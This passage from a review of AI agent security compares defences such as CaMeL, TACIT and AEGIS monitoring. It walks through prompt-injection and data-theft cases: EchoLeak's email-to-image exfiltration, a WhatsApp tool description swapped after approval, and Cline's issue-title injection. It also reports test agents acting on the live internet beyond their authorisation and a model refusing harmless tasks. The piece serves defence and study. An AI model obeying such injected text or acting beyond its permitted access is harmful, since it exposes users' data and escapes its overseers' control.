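An attacker can also influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent's program may include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advert as a cookie notice and get the agent to click it. Policies help less here because the same click can close a notice or delete a file. The adapted system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

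Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted material. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the file, an agent that pays the attacker is still doing what the user literally asked. A policy can block the payment, but only by treating the file as untrusted, even though the user told the agent to follow it.

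### Newer designs

Several systems from 2026 use related ideas, but none has shown clearly better results than CaMeL on both security and tasks completed. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), comes closest. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL without a separate planner. The benchmark counted only one successful attack, and that was arguably a scoring error, because the agent booked the right hotel but quoted its reviews, in which the attacker had recommended another hotel.

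*SPA* (2026) shows that stopping the last few attacks can leave an agent completing far fewer tasks. Without checks on where data came from, four of 949 attacks succeeded. The checks stopped all four, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 29%. *Environment Steering* (2026) reports that rules on data flow improved both task success and security on AgentDojo, but the comparison is with undefended agents.

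When a policy blocks an action, an agent can also recover the lost work by asking a person for approval. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore counts how often an agent needs approval. Its system, PRUDENTIA, completed more tasks without any approvals than earlier agents that track data flow did, which could reduce consent fatigue.

### Monitoring agents on a supercomputer

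Li and colleagues assume that some hijacks will succeed and try to catch them quickly. Their system, AEGIS, gives each agent a profile that sets out which files, network addresses and tools the agent may use and how much data it may send. A user can write the profile or choose a template, or a language model can derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's job number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

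A monitor in each machine's operating system records the agent's activity and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. The verifier compares the report with the profile and looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

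In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four attacks in each of three runs, typically after half a second. The attacks were a poisoned data file, an instruction in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and several agents cooperating to smuggle out data. With reports every ten seconds instead of every second, detection took five seconds. The agents typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection, which is a trivial amount of research data but enough for a password or an API key.

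In normal use, the verifier added less than 0.055% to processor load, but file reading slowed by 28% in a deliberately harsh test. AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could still be several per cent.

The detection results also need caution. In a separate simulation, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only with a list of known attack patterns. That list is off by default, and an attacker could evade it by rewording. The researchers wrote all the attacks themselves and did not test an attacker who tries to stay within the profile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that if a profile is too permissive, harmful actions within it don't count as violations.

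### Comparing the tests

| Test | What the attacker could do | Useful work lost | What had to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-based permissions (Noyan) | Nothing, as every task was legitimate | 23% of tasks lost a needed permission | Task description, classifier, and the software that assigns tasks and credentials |
| CaMeL without policies (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | Plant fixed instructions in what the agent reads | 7 to 40 percentage points of completed tasks, depending on the model | User's request, tool descriptions, interpreter |
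| AEGIS (Li and colleagues) | Carry out four scripted attacks | No false alarms in 42 actions | Operating system, monitors, verifier, job scheduler |

None of these attackers adapted to the defence. *Bounded Agents* describes a harder test, which assumes that the attacker already controls the model. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. Their limits on delegated authority stopped every attempt to steal data but reduced the work completed by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on how strict the limits were. This is the right kind of test for zero trust because it measures what a hijacked agent can do, regardless of how easily someone can hijack it.

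The losses in the table are not directly comparable. A task that lacks a permission might continue after someone approves it, whereas a CaMeL program with no suitable path fails. The designs also mostly shift trust to other components rather than remove it. Noyan's classifier and the optional profile-writer in AEGIS are language models that read a task description, so someone who can write part of that description may be able to loosen the controls. CaMeL's planner is also a language model, but it reads only trusted text.

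Benchmarks can compare defences under the same conditions, but they can't show how often a deployed agent will be attacked or how much damage a successful attack will do. An attack success rate gives the same weight to a harmless email to a stranger as to the theft of a whole database. Models may also behave differently in tests than in deployment. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that Fable 5 refused so many harmless tasks because it associated AgentDojo's environment with attacks.

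The tests also assume that the defence is set up correctly and stays unchanged. If agents keep failing because they lack a permission, an administrator may give them broader access, and the published results then no longer apply to the system in use.

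## What incidents and surveys show

Incidents can show how defences fail in ordinary companies with old keys and careless settings, while controlled tests measure defences under conditions that researchers choose. Two of the best-known cases, EchoLeak and the WhatsApp attack, come from security researchers and have no known victims. The largest confirmed theft used stolen keys and didn't involve tricking a model.

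### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats and passing the results to a language model. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending one email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the finders' account:

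1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that seem to be meant for the employee. It never mentions AI, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injections lets it through.
2. The email repeats the instructions under many headings, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, so that Copilot's search finds it for many different questions.
3. The employee asks Copilot about one of these topics. Copilot reads the email alongside internal documents and follows an instruction to put the most sensitive information it has into the web address of an image.
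4. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them.
5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the attacker routes the request through an approved Teams service that fetches any address it receives. The request carries the data to the attacker's server.

The employee didn't have to click anything, and the email told Copilot never to mention it. An attacker could have taken anything in the text Copilot was working from, including chat history and any files it had retrieved.

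There is no evidence that EchoLeak harmed a customer. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, also reports no sign of real attacks. Customers would have struggled to notice an attack, since Copilot's answer gave no hint of the email.

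The list of approved image sites was the safeguard closest to zero trust, because it could limit the damage after a hijack. It failed because it allowed a whole Microsoft domain, including a service that would forward requests anywhere. Older network-perimeter security makes the same mistake on a larger scale by trusting everything inside the network. A narrower list would plausibly have stopped the automatic leak, although an employee could still have clicked on a malicious link.

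Ravia sees a deeper failure of least privilege, in which an outside email could direct how Copilot used internal data, much as Hardy's user used the compiler's authority. Keeping outside email away from internal files would have stopped the attack, but Copilot could then no longer answer questions that needed both. Narrower permissions for Copilot would have helped less, since employees wanted it to read those files.

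The finders' accounts differ on whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have done so. Aim Labs' question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore outside email. A possible explanation, from Reddy and Gujral, is that Microsoft reportedly introduced such options with its patches.

### The Salesloft Drift token theft

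Drift, a Salesloft product, is a chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It used OAuth tokens to reach those businesses' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many companies keep sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records.

Salesloft's investigation found that the attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the attack (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and keys that might give access to other systems.

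CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* reports that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce, however, spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Salesloft first indicated that the attack affected only customers with a Salesforce connection, but Google later found that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

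One victim, the internet company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days counting records and learning the system's limits. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide what they had done. Cloudflare later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Salesforce and Salesloft didn't notify Cloudflare until 23 August, six days after the theft.

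The identity company Okta also used Drift, and the attackers tried a stolen token on its Salesforce system. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved network addresses. Drift had published its addresses before the attack, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), so other customers could have set up the same restriction.

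This is the strongest evidence from any of these incidents that a particular control works. Okta and the victims differed in many ways, but Okta's logs show a stolen token failing because of one setting. The setting fits zero trust because it made network location an extra condition on a valid token, rather than trusting location alone.

Okta also recommends proof of possession, which it sells, but this attack didn't test it. The attackers had been inside Drift's cloud environment. If they could also have taken Drift's private keys or sent requests from its servers, neither proof of possession nor a list of allowed IP addresses would have been certain to stop them.

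Least privilege would probably have reduced the losses. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which hardly seems to require the ability to export every support case. Shorter token lifetimes alone would have helped less, because the main export took three minutes.

Attackers have since repeated the method. In October 2025 they stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with access to customers' Salesforce systems. In March 2026 an attacker used a token stolen from Context.ai to enter the Google account of an employee at Vercel, a web-hosting company, and then reached Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro lists both steps as confirmed by Vercel, but treats the reported sale of Vercel's data as unverified because only the alleged seller has claimed it.

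### The WhatsApp demonstration

The best-known poisoned tool was built for a demonstration and stole nothing from real users. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) showed how a tool offering a "fact of the day" could take a user's WhatsApp messages. The researchers connected an agent to two MCP servers, a trusted one for WhatsApp and a malicious one they controlled.

The tool's description was harmless when the user approved it. When the server started a second time, it supplied a new description that told the agent to send any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and attach the user's earlier chats. The attack didn't require the agent to call the malicious tool, because the description was already in the text the agent read.

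Approving the tool once gave no protection because the approval covered a description that the server could later replace. Some agent programs showed the user the description at the start but didn't tell them when it changed. The user still had to confirm each outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the word "Hi". The stolen chats were so far to the right that the user had to scroll to see them.

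Invariant Labs points out that running the malicious server in a sandbox would not have helped, because the agent sent the data through the trusted WhatsApp server. A program could instead store a fingerprint of each approved tool description and block the tool if its description changes. This follows the zero-trust practice of repeating checks after granting access, and would plausibly have stopped this version of the attack. It would not stop a tool whose description was malicious from the start, which would require software outside the model to compare each recipient with the one the user chose.

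CaMeL's published results don't show whether it would have helped, because its tests assumed trustworthy tool descriptions. Invariant Labs also got an agent to leak the user's contacts using only an incoming WhatsApp message. That attack was slightly harder, and the researchers suggest that models may give less weight to a tool's output than to its description. The company sells security software for agents, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the problem, but it published the text of both attacks for others to examine.

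### The Cline attack of 2026

The best-documented real attack of 2026 involved Cline, an open-source coding assistant with millions of users. It probably combined prompt injection with stolen credentials. *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), written by the researcher who found the flaw, describes how Cline's developers set up an agent in December 2025 to sort the bug reports and requests posted on Cline's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post one, and its title went straight into the prompt of the agent, which could run commands.

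In tests on a copy of Cline's code repository, the agent installed a package every time a title told it to. The agent had only limited access to the repository and didn't hold the keys for publishing software. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could use the agent to plant code in the cache, wait for the nightly job to run it, and steal that job's keys, which could also publish the versions ordinary users installed.

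The researcher reported the flaw on 1 January and went public on 9 February after several more attempts to reach Cline. Cline removed the agent within about half an hour, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. It also tried to cancel its publishing keys but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the still-active key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw.

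The Hacker News (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads, though one machine may account for several. Cline maintains that "no malicious code was delivered", while OSV's vulnerability database entry *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) classifies the package as malicious. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Cline's own program was unchanged but the package installed powerful software without the user's consent.

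Nobody has proved that the attacker got in through the agent. The researcher calls the agent "the most obvious path" and found signs of tampering in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February. According to the published timeline, someone had also opened and closed a series of test reports by 31 January, using an account with a name resembling GitHub's own. This evidence is circumstantial but fits the prompt-injection explanation well.

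If that explanation is right, ordinary zero-trust controls could plausibly have stopped the attack at several points. An agent that sorts bug reports doesn't need to run commands. Segmentation would have kept its cache away from the release job, and a credential limited to test versions wouldn't have let the attacker publish the main product. Cline's normal release process did require a developer's approval, but the stolen key let the attacker bypass that process.

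Cline's release job now proves its identity to the npm package registry instead of using a stored key like the one that stayed active in February. An attacker who can run code inside the job might still be able to publish through it, so the job also needs protection from untrusted files.

### Models that left their test environments

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta entered real organisations' systems during tests in July and August 2026. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs.

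These cases are failures of segmentation. They differ from hijackings because no outside attacker redirected the agents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected the tests to the internet. It also found that the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. A working network barrier would have kept the agents out of outside systems whatever they believed.

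In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published practices aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies recommend limiting network access to an approved list where possible, sending necessary traffic through a monitored gateway, and using infrastructure that testers discard after one use. They also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to test barriers before relying on them. The last recommendation closely fits the Anthropic cases, because testing can show whether a barrier described in the test plan actually exists.

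The agencies' definition of a control incident excludes actions that an adversary directed, whether through prompt injection or a backdoor planted in the model. An attack like EchoLeak would therefore not count, and a tally of control incidents would be a poor measure of how often attackers hijack agents.

### Disclosure and surveys

Public cases are a poor guide to how often attacks happen or how often controls stop them. Companies rarely announce attacks that failed, although Okta did in an article that also promoted its products. Victims also choose what to disclose. According to CyberScoop, Salesloft's September 2025 update still didn't explain how the attackers had got into its GitHub account. It's also impossible to rerun the Cline attack using a key with fewer permissions to see what would have changed.

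Surveys include companies that never publish incident reports, but most are run by firms that sell products meant to address the problem. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its *State of AI Agent Security 2026*. About 22% said their teams treated agents as independent entities with their own identities, and about 46% said they used shared API keys for connections between agents. On average, respondents said that 47% of their organisation's agents were "actively monitored or secured". That phrase groups monitoring with security, although a company can log everything an agent does without restricting any of it.

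Gravitee's survey found that 88% of organisations had "confirmed or suspected" security incidents involving agents in the past year. That figure may include false alarms and incidents in which no attacker hijacked an agent. The answers about identities and keys are probably more reliable because they concern a company's own setup, though respondents may not know about every agent their colleagues use.

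In a 2025 survey of 353 IT professionals commissioned by SailPoint, which sells identity-management software, 80% said their companies' agents had taken unintended actions, such as reaching systems they weren't authorised to use. That figure doesn't measure hijacking, because vague instructions and software bugs can also cause unintended actions. In the same survey, 44% said they had policies for securing agents, but software doesn't necessarily enforce those policies.
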